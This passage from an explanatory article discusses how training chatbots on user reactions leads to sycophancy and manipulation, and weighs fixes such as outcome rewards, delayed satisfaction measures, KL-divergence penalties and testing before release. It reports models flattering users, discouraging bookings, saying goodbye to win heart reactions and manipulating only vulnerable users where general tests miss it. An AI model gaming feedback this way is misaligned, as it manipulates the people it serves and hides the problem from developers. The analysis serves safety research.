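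Feng and colleagues' experiments with Llama support this approach. Training on sentiment alone lowered task success, and adding a reward for completed tasks reversed the decline. But the check must measure the outcome that matters. Williams and colleagues' filter caught false claims about bookings but missed attempts to discourage customers from booking. Rewarding completed bookings would also have removed the incentive to discourage them, but a conversation with a therapist leaves no comparable record of the outcome.

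### Measuring benefit later

Collecting feedback later gives the user time to find out whether the advice worked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the model's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not report a test of this change.

Even long-term satisfaction can reflect users' approval rather than how much they benefit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the assistant that flattered them, so rewarding a model when users return could encourage flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how satisfied participants were with other people, which is closer to measuring benefit. That satisfaction declined while the ratings after each session stayed favourable.

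Such measures are easier to use for comparing versions than for rewarding individual answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A developer would need about 400 people per version, and a three-week wait, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, the result would not show which of a person's many conversations was responsible.

### Limiting how far the model moves

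The usual penalty for departing from the original model is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures that departure. In the three-answer example, training with a penalty of strength β settles at the mixture of answers that unpenalised training reaches at time 1/β. A β of about 0.22 would stop it at the peak, where 72% of answers are correct.

Limiting how far each update can move the model from its previous version slows the change and gives the developer time to notice a problem, but enough small updates will still take the model past the peak. With either kind of limit, the developer needs a separate measure of benefit to find where the peak is.

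The experiments with real people are not very encouraging. Jaques and colleagues penalised departures from the original model, but their chatbots still drew better reactions without getting better quality ratings. Han and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, and Meta's chatbot still learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with heart reactions.

### Testing before release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The testers were uneasy about the April version, which is one piece of evidence for giving their impressions more weight. Automatic tests can also detect broad differences, as they did between the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

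General tests are less likely to detect harmful behaviour aimed at a few people, because they may never contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. Random inspection would need to cover many users. If 2% of users can be manipulated, a reviewer who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users will find two such users on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Testing the assistant with users who seem dependent, distressed or easily persuaded would find the problem sooner.
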